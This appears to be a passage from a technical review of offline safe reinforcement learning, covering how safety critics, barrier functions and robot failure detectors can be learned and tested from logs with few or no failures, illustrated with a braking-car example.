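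V-OCBF trains its barrier B toward a target similar to the feasible Bellman operator's. Like FISOR, it takes an asymmetrically weighted average of logged outcomes, so training uses only logged actions.

V-OCBF uses a learned dynamics model only when the controller runs. The safety filter needs the model to predict how each action would change B. Tayal and colleagues tested three setups on the simulated car: this one, one that used the true dynamics, and one whose barrier was trained through the learned model.

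| Dynamics behind the barrier's training | Dynamics used by the filter | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged steps | True | 99.52% | 55.91 |
| Logged steps | Learned | 98.28% | 54.93 |
| Learned model | Learned | 94.64% | 46.40 |

Training through the model roughly tripled the share of unsafe episodes, from 1.7 to 5.4 percent. Using a worse model only in the filter did less harm. With a quarter of the training, the model's prediction error tripled, but only 3.68 percent of episodes were unsafe.

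Tayal and colleagues explain that the model allows training to include actions the log doesn't support. That explanation doesn't fit this test well, because the random steering in the car's log covered the full permitted range. Ordinary prediction errors seem a more likely cause, since a search for the safest predicted outcome tends to select errors that make an outcome look safer than it is. The test doesn't separate the two explanations.

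### Do the two findings conflict?

A learned model helped PROCO and harmed V-OCBF, but the two methods used very different logs. V-OCBF's simulated-car log already covered the whole area, so the model's predictions could add little new information and could introduce errors. PROCO's log contained no violations, so even rough predictions could supply the missing unsafe examples. When Xue and colleagues restored all the unsafe data, adding PROCO became a trade-off between safety and reward.

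PROCO also limits the damage from wrong predictions. It predicts only one step from a real state, keeps only the predicted violations and uses the worst of five predictions, so most errors make the critic more cautious. Its average safety cost was seven times as high with five-step predictions as with one-step predictions, which supports Tayal and colleagues' warning about training a critic through a learned model.

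Neither method would recover the driver's missing 75 m. V-OCBF never evaluates hard braking. PROCO can simulate it, but the networks' prediction of its effect would be a guess, and the written rule contains no information about the brakes.

### Choosing the rule after training

Because the rule and the dynamics are separate, a system can learn the dynamics first and receive the rule later. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter that lets a user specify what to avoid by providing an image of it. In one example, a robot arm sweeping a table must keep objects out of one area, and later collect them there while avoiding another.

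The filter measures how similar the robot's current situation is to the user's image and treats a similarity above a threshold as a violation. The label h is the similarity minus the threshold, so it is graded. During training, the method draws random images from the log and treats each as a possible failure, so the filter learns to avoid many situations inside the world model.

The method sets the threshold using image pairs that people have judged similar. With 99 pairs and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th-highest similarity score. This limits how often the filter misses a failure of the kind shown, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic will predict the failure in time.

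The approach works without recorded violations when the forbidden situation is harmless to visit. In the simulated test, a world model learned from 4,000 runs of a car steering at random, without any failure labels. The log covered the dynamics of the forbidden area because the car could drive through it before anyone declared it off limits. With a real wall, a user could supply a picture of a crash, but the log would still contain no hard braking.

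### Physical priors in industrial plants

Industrial plants are a natural place to use physics because they often have clear limits and narrow logs. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the fans and water valves that cool a working data centre in China. The logs came from conventional controllers and covered a limited range of conditions. The rule was simply that the air reaching the servers had to stay below 25 °C.

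The team built two kinds of prior knowledge into the dynamics model. The first was a graph linking nearby temperature sensors to one another and to the cooling units that affect them. The second was time-reversal symmetry, the idea that the basic laws of physics work the same forward and backward in time. One network, f, predicts the change from a state to the next, and another, g, predicts the change back. Training penalises any difference between f and −g. The policy is also penalised for choosing actions where f and −g differ, since the difference helps identify unreliable predictions outside the log.

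Both priors reduced prediction errors, especially several steps ahead. In six-hour tests on a smaller system with 22 servers, the controller also saved more energy with the symmetry than without it.

The symmetry doesn't reveal a missing physical limit, though. Let b(u) be the car's deceleration at pedal position u. Over one second, the forward network should predict a change in speed of −b(u), and the reverse network should predict +b(u). These add up to zero for any function b, whether it levels off at 2 m/s² or reaches 8 m/s². Checking the symmetry can therefore show that the two networks are inconsistent with each other, but they may still be wrong about the brakes even if they are consistent.

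In the data centre, the controller ran for more than 2,000 hours without exceeding a limit and improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21 percent. On the smaller system, it also stayed within a stricter limit of 22 °C at low, medium and high server load. Zhan and colleagues report that it outperformed all the alternatives they tried, including FISOR.

These are strong results for safe operation, but they provide little information about the boundary. In place of a feasibility critic, the controller uses a penalty for each temperature sensor proportional to ln(1 + e^(T−ρ)), where T is the temperature and ρ is the limit. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The penalty kept the room well below the limit, so the trial could not show how much heat the system can handle at full cooling, which is the equivalent of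 the car's maximum braking.

*Sample Efficient Offline RL via T-Symmetry Enforced Latent State-Stitching* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on the symmetry. Its policy chooses a desirable next state, and a second model finds the action that should lead there, with no direct penalty for unfamiliar actions. The method outperformed existing ones on small datasets, including in an industrial test environment. A policy that can choose unfamiliar actions might discover useful hard braking, but it also depends more on the model being right about those actions.

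Other plant controllers use the historical data itself as the limit. *HOFLON* (2025), a method for starting up chemical processes and switching between products, requires the controller to stay within the combinations of states and actions found in past records. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes two projects, one on a bioprocess and one on a distillation column, that began with historical records and then fine-tuned the controller online.

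## Which new data would show the boundary?

Pessimism, artificial examples and physical assumptions all substitute for evidence that the log lacks. If someone can collect that evidence, a safe run proves more about its starting state than a crash does. In a deterministic system, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, one safe run proves that its starting state is feasible, while one crash proves only that the actions in that run failed. Proving the state infeasible requires ruling out every other sequence of actions, and three choices at each of ten steps give 59,049 sequences in total.

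If the car makes an emergency stop from 20 m/s within 40 m, then 40 m is feasible at that speed. Every longer distance is feasible too, since a car 60 m away can hold its speed for 20 m and then make the same stop. A crash at the same speed from 20 m away proves that 20 m is infeasible only if the driver braked fully the whole way. In that case every shorter distance is also infeasible, and the boundary lies between 20 and 40 m. This reasoning assumes that braking harder always stops the car sooner. A robot arm holding an open bag rarely has one action that is obviously the safest, so a failure is weaker evidence that no action would have worked.

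A critic like FISOR's, which compares only logged actions, can miss this asymmetry. If the driver never braked in the only logged run from 40 m, the critic will classify 40 m as infeasible. Carelessly chosen failure data can therefore make the learned safe region too small.

### Near misses and distant crashes

The table shows what we could prove from five trials at 20 m/s if we knew that full braking is the safest action but didn't know how strong the brakes are. The log records only whether the car hit the wall.

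| Trial | Outcome | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at 5 m/s² from 40 m | Stops at the wall's face | 40 m or more is feasible |
| No braking from 40 m | Hits the wall at 20 m/s | Coasting from 40 m fails |
| Full braking from 26 m | Stops 1 m short | 26 m or more is feasible |
| Full braking from 24 m | Hits the wall at 4 m/s | 24 m or less is infeasible |
| Full braking from 5 m | Hits the wall at 17.9 m/s | 5 m or less is infeasible |

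The two near-failures, at 24 and 26 m, locate the boundary to within 2 m. The most violent crash, with no braking, does not help locate it.

Recording the impact speed makes a crash more informative. A car that brakes fully from speed v and hits the wall at speed w after d metres decelerated at (v² − w²)/2d, so even the crash from 5 m is enough to calculate a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a boundary at 25 m. But measurement error matters much less for a crash that starts near the boundary. If the speed reading can be off by 0.5 m/s, the crash from 5 m places the boundary between about 20 and 32 m, while the crash from 24 m places it between 24.8 and 25.3 m.

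Data about failures can still omit near-failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) discusses predictors that warn when a walking robot is about to fall. If every training run leads up to a single final event, the data will include few cases where a robot stumbles, recovers and falls later, even though the recovery proves that the stumble was survivable. The labels also depend on time thresholds that separate safe states from ambiguous or unsafe ones, so moving a threshold changes which states the predictor learns to treat as safe.

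### Computing trajectories that barely stay safe

Random sampling produces few near misses, so *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) computes them instead. A trajectory that barely stays safe touches the edge of the failure set without crossing it. At that moment, h = 0 and has stopped rising. If h were still rising, the system would enter the failure set unless it could change direction instantly.

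The method searches for such touching points and then runs the system backward in time from each one. It chooses the controls using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory satisfies. The principle pairs each state with a second vector, the adjoint, which measures how a small change in that state would affect h at the touching point. The method picks the control that, according to the adjoint, keeps h lowest at that point.

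For the car, h = −d rises at a rate equal to the speed, so the touching point is the car at rest against the wall. Running full braking backward in time from there gives states exactly on the safety boundary, including 4 m from the wall at 8 m/s after one second, 16 m at 16 m/s after two, and 25 m at 20 m/s after two and a half.

The calculation requires a smooth, known model of the dynamics and a known h. If the model's braking limit were 2 m/s², the calculation would return 100 m instead of 25 m, so it can't supply the facts missing from the driver's log. It can, however, show where a test would be most useful. Suppose an engineer has two candidate models, with braking limits of 4 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, their boundaries are at 50 and 25 m, so stopping with full braking from just over 50 m would distinguish the models without a crash under either.

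Dallas and colleagues used boundary sampling to train networks that estimate the feasibility value for a racing car. The state has eight components, including speed, sideslip and steering angle, and the car must stay within 3 m of the centre line of an oval track. They trained each network with 40 percent of the samples from inside the permitted states and 60 percent from near the boundary, using either the computed trajectories or uniform boundary sampling. They shifted the boundary samples sideways by up to 10 cm, so that some were safe and some weren't.

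After 30,000 rounds of training, the computed samples cut a two-layer network's failure rate from 66 to 30 percent, but a three-layer network's only from 50 to 45 percent. The gap narrowed with longer training, which brought failure rates as low as 8 percent. A longer horizon raised failure rates for both sampling methods. After 70,000 rounds, the computed samples cut the three-layer network's failure rate from 35 to 16 percent with a 4.5-second horizon, and from 47 to 36 percent with a 6-second one.

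The learned regions were also more accurate. For the two-layer network at 30,000 rounds, the overlap with the reference region rose from 0.40 to 0.70 (1 is a perfect match). In the example that Dallas and colleagues plotted, uniform sampling produced a region that was too large, so it included unsafe states. The exact region is too hard to compute for this car, so the reference came from a larger network with more training. The comparison would miss any errors that the networks share.

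The team then put a filter trained this way on a real car while a driver tried to race around the oval. The car stayed on the track, and the filter slowed it from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the turns. On one turn the driver steered too little, and the car left the track in a simulation that used only the driver's inputs. The test shows the filter works on hardware, but the team measured the advantage over uniform sampling only in simulation.

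### How much failure data is enough?

Xue and colleagues trained FISOR and PROCO on 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the unsafe data in the original benchmark. PROCO was much safer than FISOR when real failures were scarce, and lost its clear advantage only when both methods were trained on all the unsafe data.

A small amount of failure data helped more on velocity tasks than on navigation tasks. On the five velocity tasks, restoring 10 percent of the unsafe data cut FISOR's average cost from 8.0 times the limit to between 2.2 and 2.7 times, depending on which data were randomly selected. On the 12 navigation tasks, the average fell only from 11.8 times the limit to between 8.4 and 9.1 times. The shape of the boundary probably explains much of the difference. A speed limit is a threshold on one quantity, so a few violations can locate it. A robot among obstacles can fail from many directions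 and at many speeds, so a random tenth of the failures leaves much of that boundary uncovered.

Adding real failures to the log made PROCO slightly less safe. Xue and colleagues tested three random selections, each containing 10 percent of the unsafe data. PROCO's average cost rose from 0.60 to between 0.73 and 0.76, and with each selection it met the cost limit on 11 tasks instead of 15. Adding more unsafe data raised the cost moderately and left the reward about the same. Xue and colleagues think this happens because the policy partly imitates the log, so unsafe data gives it more unsafe actions to copy. If they are right, engineers should give failures to the critic but limit what the policy can copy from them.

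The unsafe samples were random, so these results can't show how many well-chosen near-failures would have the same effect. The car example suggests the number could be much smaller.

### Crashing on purpose

Deliberate failures show which states lie outside the safe region, provided the tester uses the safest available action. They are practical when the tester can make the failure harmless. On a test track, a painted line can replace the wall, and overshooting the line shows as much about the car's brakes as a crash would. Braking to a full stop on an empty track would provide the same information.

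This substitution doesn't work when the failure depends on contact. Learning how a stack of blocks falls requires touching the blocks. In the earlier block-plucking test, training on successes alone produced a worse filter than training on both successes and failures.

The order of trials determines how many end in crashes. Suppose a tester knows that the boundary is between 20 and 40 m and wants to locate it to within 2 m. Halving the interval each time takes four full-braking trials, at 30, 25, 22.5 and 23.75 m, and the last two end in crashes. Moving inward from 40 m in 2 m steps takes eight trials, but only the last ends in a crash, at 4 m/s. The second plan takes longer but causes much less damage.

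In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) let the learner choose its own trials. They used a Gaussian process to learn how safe each combination of state and action is. This statistical model gives both an estimate and an uncertainty for untried actions. Using the unfinished estimate greatly reduced failures, but the method can guarantee safety only once learning is complete, so it suits a simulator or a cheap robot better than a car on a public road.

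### When a person takes over

Intervention logs can show that the system can recover from a state, but the usual labels may mark that state as unsafe. Suppose a self-driving car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s when a supervisor takes over and brakes at 5 m/s². The car stops 5 m short, so 45 m is feasible at that speed. If engineers mark the takeover as a violation, with h = 25, the critic learns that it is infeasible. It would be better to keep the recovery in the log and label it as a safe run.

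A supervisor's recovery counts as evidence that a state is recoverable only if the controller could have done the same thing. For example, a technician who catches a falling robot doesn't prove that the robot could have saved itself. A run that the supervisor only halts contains no recovery.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that many different policies can satisfy a supervisor who only presses an emergency stop. In one test, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. The team's method also keeps the new policy close to an earlier one that encodes some knowledge of the task, and a policy trained this way learned to land.

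They also point out that an action that draws no stop can still be wrong, because it may lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable. Such a state is equivalent to a safe-but-infeasible one, except that it leads to a supervisor's stop instead of a crash. Late reactions make the stops harder to use as evidence. A supervisor who takes one second to react to a car at 20 m/s marks a point 20 m past the one that caused concern. When Pronovost and colleagues added a fixed delay to the stops, the policy trained only to avoid them got worse, while their own method continued to perform well. All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated.

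Real people may intervene for reasons other than imminent failure. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's action in only 52 to 70 percent of cases. A critic that treated every such takeover as a near-failure would learn to label states where people become impatient as close to the safety boundary.

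Clear instructions to the supervisor can prevent this. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), installers intervene to keep the robot in states from which it can still recover, and they don't correct mildly poor work. The resulting data is concentrated on states near failure, such as an unstable vacuum grip or a part that binds during insertion, and on the recoveries that follow. This is risky because the robot has to come close to failure each time, and the only protection is human judgement and reaction speed.

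### Runs that people mark as undesirable

Labeling a whole run as bad is often easier than identifying when it went wrong. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from a few runs labeled this way and a larger log without cost or reward labels. Recordings of drivers running red lights are one possible source of the bad runs. These runs must earn high reward and break the rules "by a large margin", so they are far past the boundary by definition. In the experiments, the team drew 50 of them at random from the highest-cost 30 percent of each dataset, excluding runs with low reward. On the Walker2d velocity task, their average cost was 616, compared with 125 for the larger log.

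The method learns a cost for each step by comparing short segments. It adds up the discounted costs of a segment from an undesirable run, C_N, and of one from the larger log, C_U, and trains the cost model to raise

e^(C_N) / (e^(C_N) + e^(C_U)).

This expression depends only on the difference between C_N and C_U. Since the segments have equal length, adding the same amount to the cost of every step doesn't change its value. The model can therefore learn from the comparison which behaviour is worse, but not the cost at which behaviour becomes unsafe. The policy imitates the larger log, with an adjustable penalty on predicted cost, and doesn't use such a threshold either.

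On six tasks from the DSRL benchmark, the method was about as safe as a learner with the true costs and rewards. On PointCircle2, safety gradually declined as the number of undesirable runs fell from 50 to 5, though the method still beat the alternatives. It also beat them when 20 percent of the undesirable runs were mislabeled. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, policies trained with the learned costs were safe but earned less reward than those trained with the true costs, a sign of over-conservatism.

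The main assumption is that the marked runs cover the ways things go wrong. Burnwal and colleagues also added low-reward runs to the undesirable set on two tasks. High-cost behaviours then made up too little of the set, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. The larger log also contained many violations, so these results don't show that a few bad runs can make up for a log with only safe data. The cautious driver's critic would learn from fifty recordings of cars hitting the wall at full speed that walls are dangerous, but it wouldn't learn to distinguish 24 m from 26 m.

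### Braking a little harder each time

Some methods aim to avoid any failures while collecting new data. The best-known is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts with a few settings known to be safe and assumes a limit on how quickly safety can change between similar settings. It tries a new setting only if the setting would be safe in the worst case allowed by that limit and the earlier measurements. Each result can expand the set of settings it may try.

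The same idea works for the brakes. The driver has pressed the pedal at most a quarter of the way, which decelerates the car at 2 m/s². Suppose deceleration changes by at most 8 m/s² over the full pedal travel, or 0.4 m/s² for each extra 5 percent. With the pedal at 30 percent, the worst case is 1.6 m/s², which stops the car from 20 m/s in 125 m, so the first trial starts 125 m from the wall. The car actually decelerates at 2.4 m/s² and stops in 83 m. The next trial, at 35 percent, can then start from 100 m. After 15 such trials, the pedal is fully down and the measured stopping distance is 25 m, without a crash. The assumed limit did not enlarge the proven safe region when the driver's log was the only data, but combined with new trials it is enough to find the whole missing 75 m.

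On a wet road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s², the stopping distance would level off at 50 m, again without a crash. A sudden change that breaks the assumption could still cause one. If the tyres locked at 55 percent and deceleration dropped from 4 to 2 m/s², the car, starting that trial 56 m from the wall, would hit it at 13 m/s unless the driver eased off in time.

Learning can also start from a known safe controller. AutoSafe, the method in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), blends a policy that pursues the task with one that keeps the system safe. The safe policy gets more weight as the system approaches the boundary, and its weight in a given state can fall once the learner has shown that it can remain safe. The method has run in simulation and on a real cart-pole, a cart that balances an upright pole. It depends on the safe policy and the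 safety margin being correct near the boundary, where there is the least evidence.

A learner may not need to know the entire boundary. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) study a filter that replaces a controller's unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They prove that the filter has to exclude only the critical set, meaning the failure-causing actions at least as close to the controller's choice as the nearest safe action. It can misclassify more distant actions because it would never select them.

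They tested this on a toy hovercraft with one state variable and one control, starting with a cautious estimate of the safe set. After 196 samples and four failures, the filter kept the craft safe when it started in nearly any feasible state. The learned set missed 43 percent of the safe combinations of state and action, but the filter's actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2 percent of the control range. When the controller chose actions at random, nearly all the combinations mattered, and the learned set missed 9 percent after 197 samples.

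The new data should therefore come from the controller that the filter will supervise. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that if a safety policy collects the data, the robot may never grasp the bag it has to move, so the data will contain few of the actions that the critic later has to evaluate. But if the controller keeps learning, its actions change. Massiani and colleagues note that the critical set changes with the controller, so data that was sufficient for one version may not be sufficient for the next.

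## How can a learned region be tested without failures?

A learned region needs checking before a controller relies on it, but often the only data available is more of the same safe log. The usual method is to train on part of the log and measure accuracy on the rest. If the log contains no violations, this method favours permissive critics over cautious ones.

Suppose the held-back states are all at 20 m/s and at least 100 m from the wall. A critic with the correct boundary at 25 m scores 100 percent, as does one with its boundary at 5 m or one that classifies every state as feasible. A critic with its boundary at 105 m scores lower because it rejects a few logged states. The test can therefore detect over-conservatism inside the logged region, but it can't detect false safety anywhere. Balanced accuracy doesn't help because it includes the share of infeasible states classified correctly,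 which is 0/0 when there are none.

Some of the "safe" labels may also be wrong, in which case a critic that correctly flagged a failure would be scored as raising a false alarm. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that robot datasets usually get their labels from the robot's own success detector or a scripted check at the end. In simulation, joint measurements exposed almost all the failed transfers that the robot had recorded as successes, but only some of the failed insertions.

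### What can a clean record prove?

Runs without a failure do limit how often failures can happen. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1−p) ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n for small p.

By the rule of three, a thousand runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million such runs.

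The runs must be independent, and the record must be complete. A thousand drives on one dry road provide little evidence about safety on ice, and the bound is invalid if someone deleted the crashes. A run that a supervisor halted doesn't count as failure-free.

The bound covers only the behavior policy under the logged conditions. Suppose a new controller drives at 20 m/s until 60 m from the wall, then brakes fully. It never crashes in a car that can brake at 8 m/s², but crashes on every approach in a car limited to 2 m/s². The cautious driver could have recorded 1,000 runs without a crash in either car.

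The bound on the driver's failure rate is still useful if the new controller rarely departs from the driver's behavior. If the controller drives as the driver did except on a share ε of runs, its failure rate is at most the driver's rate plus ε. With ε at 1 percent, the driver's bound of 0.3 percent rises to 1.3 percent. If the controller enters the unlogged stretch on every approach, ε is 100 percent, so the bound no longer limits its failure rate.

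Running the new controller provides direct evidence, but benchmark tests are short. Wang and Zhang, for example, tested each trained controller for 20 episodes per task. Twenty episodes without a violation would rule out only violation rates above 14 percent.

### The limits of conformal calibration

Many safety monitors set their alarm threshold by conformal calibration on safe runs. Suppose an engineer records the highest warning score in each of 99 safe runs and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If a new safe run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

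This guarantee holds even if the score is unrelated to danger. A monitor that drew one random number per run would satisfy it and raise the alarm on about 5 percent of safe runs and 5 percent of crashes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, acknowledge that their guarantee covers recognising successes, not failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) concludes that guaranteeing detection would take both successful and unsuccessful runs. The threshold Seo and colleagues calibrated for UNISafe has the same limit.

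Calibrating on real dangerous actions instead limits how often the filter misses a danger. Mootz and colleagues set the filter's threshold using dangerous actions held out of training. With 19 such actions, the filter refuses any action that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. A new dangerous action from the same source has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all 19 and being missed. Limiting the chance of a miss to δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 examples, which is 99 for a 1 percent limit.

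This calibration also reveals when the critic has collapsed. If the critic gives every action a score of −1, the threshold is also −1, and the filter rejects every action. The bound on missed dangers still holds, but the filter is useless.

The 5 percent miss rate is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that someone might have collected. For one set in 20, the true miss rate would be above about 15 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fixed filter misses at most 5 percent of dangers requires 59 fresh examples, and the filter must catch all of them.

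### Detecting failures from successes alone

A detector without a guarantee may still work well in practice. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* with FAIL-Detect, which monitors robots that learned by imitation. FAIL-Detect trains a warning score on successful demonstrations, then calibrates a threshold on further successful runs.

Their best score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce values far from zero, so the score is the squared length of the output. The threshold at each moment of a run is the average score at that moment in one group of successful runs, plus a margin set using a second group to target 5 percent false alarms.

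The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as placing a nut on a rod, and two tasks for a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Some tests also changed the conditions, for example by shifting the camera during a run or crumpling the towel beforehand. The main simulations used roughly 750 to 1,000 successes for calibration and 1,000 or 2,000 test runs per setting. The real-robot tasks used 17 to 30 successes for calibration and 20 or 50 test runs. The smallest calibration set left only 12 runs for setting the margin, so even a margin set at the highest observed deviation can guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most 7.7 percent.

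The average balanced accuracy was about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. These figures are optimistic because they use the best-performing score in each setting, and choosing that score requires examples of failures. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 76 percent would catch only 57 percent of failures.

Xu and colleagues report that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. The scores also did not use long histories, so a failure that looked normal at each moment could escape detection. When conditions on the real robot changed, thresholds set under the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run.

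Many failures involve familiar movements with the wrong result. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, tested detectors on robots that picked up the wrong object, did steps in the wrong order or misplaced an item. They measured performance by the correlation between alarms and real failures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On their own dataset, logpZO reached 0.33 after calibration. Another method, which also learned only from successes, tracked the objects and compared their paths and joint movements with expert runs. It reached 0.64, but it can't detect when an object has the wrong orientation because it tracks only each object's centre.

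*RAFAIL* (2026) also monitors relationships between objects and learns from successes. It reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4 percent on three real tasks, compared with 65.2 percent for the best alternative. Some of the missed failures evidently result from what the detector measures, not from the lack of failures in its training data.

Unfamiliarity is also different from failure. *EqC* (2026) notes that robots can succeed in new scenes and often fail in ordinary ones, for example when an object slips. Suppose the car's brakes wear out until they deliver only 1 m/s². At 100 m and 20 m/s, the car's speed and distance match those in the log, but it now needs 200 m to stop. They become unusual only after the car can no longer stop in time.

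Römer and colleagues tried to separate the two by raising an alarm only when observations were unfamiliar and actions were uncertain. Across five tasks, their method caught 91 percent of failures but also flagged 35 percent of successes when it used a threshold without the conformal guarantee. With the two guaranteed thresholds, it caught 72 and 59 percent of failures and flagged 16 and 13 percent of successes. Those false-alarm rates exceed the intended 1 to 10 percent, probably because the tests included altered conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover.

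### Does training on failures help?

Later comparisons suggest that failures can help, but none isolates their effect. *SAFE* (2025) introduces a detector that reads a robot policy's internal features and trains on both successes and failures. On tasks absent from training, it scored a random failure above a random success with probability 0.78, compared with 0.71 for another detector, logpZO. But logpZO also used failures, with one model trained on successes and another on failures, so the comparison shows the value of SAFE's design rather than of failure data.

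*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on tasks of very different lengths. Its detector uses a world model's predictions of what the robot's next actions will lead to. RND trains a network on successes to copy a fixed random network, then measures the copying error on new inputs. Gauge uses features from a video world model. The table shows balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

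| Detector | Training runs | About 250 steps | About 1,500 steps | About 8,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Successes | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| RND | Successes | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Gauge | Successes | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, each step scored separately | Both | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | Both | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Foresight | Both | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

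The best detector on each benchmark had trained on failures, and the success-only detectors were weak on the longest tasks. But one version of SAFE barely beat guessing, even though it trained on the same failures as the other version. The detectors also used different inputs, so failure data can't account for all of the difference.

The training failures must resemble those that occur when the detector is used. When Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on one real-robot policy and tested it on another that often recovered from mistakes, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.52. They suspect it misclassified recoveries as failures.

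Deliberately created failures may be a poor substitute for ordinary ones. *FailBench* (2026) collects 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and notes that ordinary failures are often inconspicuous, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole. The best of 13 models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Five specialist detectors tuned to recognise robot failures could be compared directly with the general models they came from, and all five did worse.

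A model can also become more sensitive to bad actions without becoming more useful, so testing sensitivity alone can favour the worse model. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), expanding a robot world model's training data raised its probability of ranking a success above a failure from 0.63 to 0.84. A different training set made its predictions most sensitive to altered actions, but the robot then opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 trials, down from 28.

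### Four stronger checks

These detectors monitor whether a task is failing, not where the safety boundary lies. Four methods check the boundary more directly, but each needs information that a safe log lacks.

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region computed on a grid | The rule, accurate dynamics and few state variables | Both kinds of error, and where they occur | Errors in the assumed dynamics |
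| Critic trained on unsafe data | Many real failures | States where the two critics disagree | Errors that both critics share |
| Formal verification | The rule and reliable limits on the dynamics | False safety | Over-conservatism |
| Reserved near-failures | Real events on both sides of the boundary | Both kinds of error in those events | Dangers unlike those events |

The most complete test compares the learned region with one computed on a grid. For a simulated car, Wang and Zhang computed the feasible region on a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 points, covering two position coordinates and the car's heading. They checked the learned regions at 60,000 states, with half the positions drawn from around the obstacle. The measured error rate depends on which states are tested. If a critic puts the boundary at 24 m instead of 25 m, it misclassifies 4 percent of infeasible distances between 0 and 25 m,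 but 20 percent of those between 20 and 25 m.

However, a grid with 91 points for each of eight state variables would have almost 5 quadrillion points. As with boundary sampling, a wrong braking limit would also put the computed boundary in the wrong place.

A critic trained on unsafe data can serve as a reference when a grid is impractical, as in Xue and colleagues' check of PROCO. Such a reference is most useful for testing a training method on a benchmark, where researchers can train one critic without the failures and another with them. Someone with enough failures to train a reference critic for the real system would usually want to use them in the controller too.

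Formal verification tries to prove that every state in the learned region satisfies the safety rules and has at least one action that keeps the system in the region. If both hold, a controller that picks such actions can keep the system safe forever under the assumed dynamics.

Suppose the learned region is d ≥ v²/16. It passes if the car can always brake at 8 m/s². If the engineers can guarantee only 4 m/s², a car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is a counterexample. After one second of full braking, it is 12 m away at 16 m/s, but the region requires at least 16 m at that speed. The smaller region d ≥ v²/8 passes.

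However, a region that starts far from the wall would also pass. Wang and Zhang prove, under mild conditions, that the feasible region is the largest set with these two properties, so proving that a smaller set has them doesn't show how much safe space it leaves out.

Near-failures can test the learned region against the real system without assuming a dynamics model. A successful recovery from a state outside the region can show that the region is too conservative, and an unavoidable failure from a state inside it can show that the region includes unsafe states. Engineers must keep these events out of training and threshold selection. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that robotics datasets often discard failed and near-failure runs or label them only coarsely, so a team may have to start saving them.

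Having only a few failures leaves a lot of uncertainty about how well a monitor works. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports monitors trained on at most 11 failures on one real task and 14 on another. The best one had a 0.84 probability of scoring a failure above a success, with an uncertainty interval of 0.64 to 1.00.

When the researchers trained the same type of monitor on equally small samples of simulated runs, it reached medians of 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 on the real robot, so the number of failures wasn't the only problem. They attribute the gap to operators who stopped failing attempts early, leaving only about two seconds of recording after the failure began. A reserved set should therefore include the events before and after each near-failure whenever it is safe to keep recording.

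### A practical order of tests

The cheapest tests should come first, because they can rule out a critic before anyone puts a machine at risk.

1. **Check the log.** Count the violations, near-failures, halted runs and deleted runs. If there are no infeasible states, held-out accuracy can't reveal false safety.
2. **Query states with a known answer.** Stopping from 20 m/s within 1 m would take 200 m/s², about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. A critic that classes this state as feasible is wrong whatever the brakes can do. Passing shows only that the critic recognises an obvious danger.
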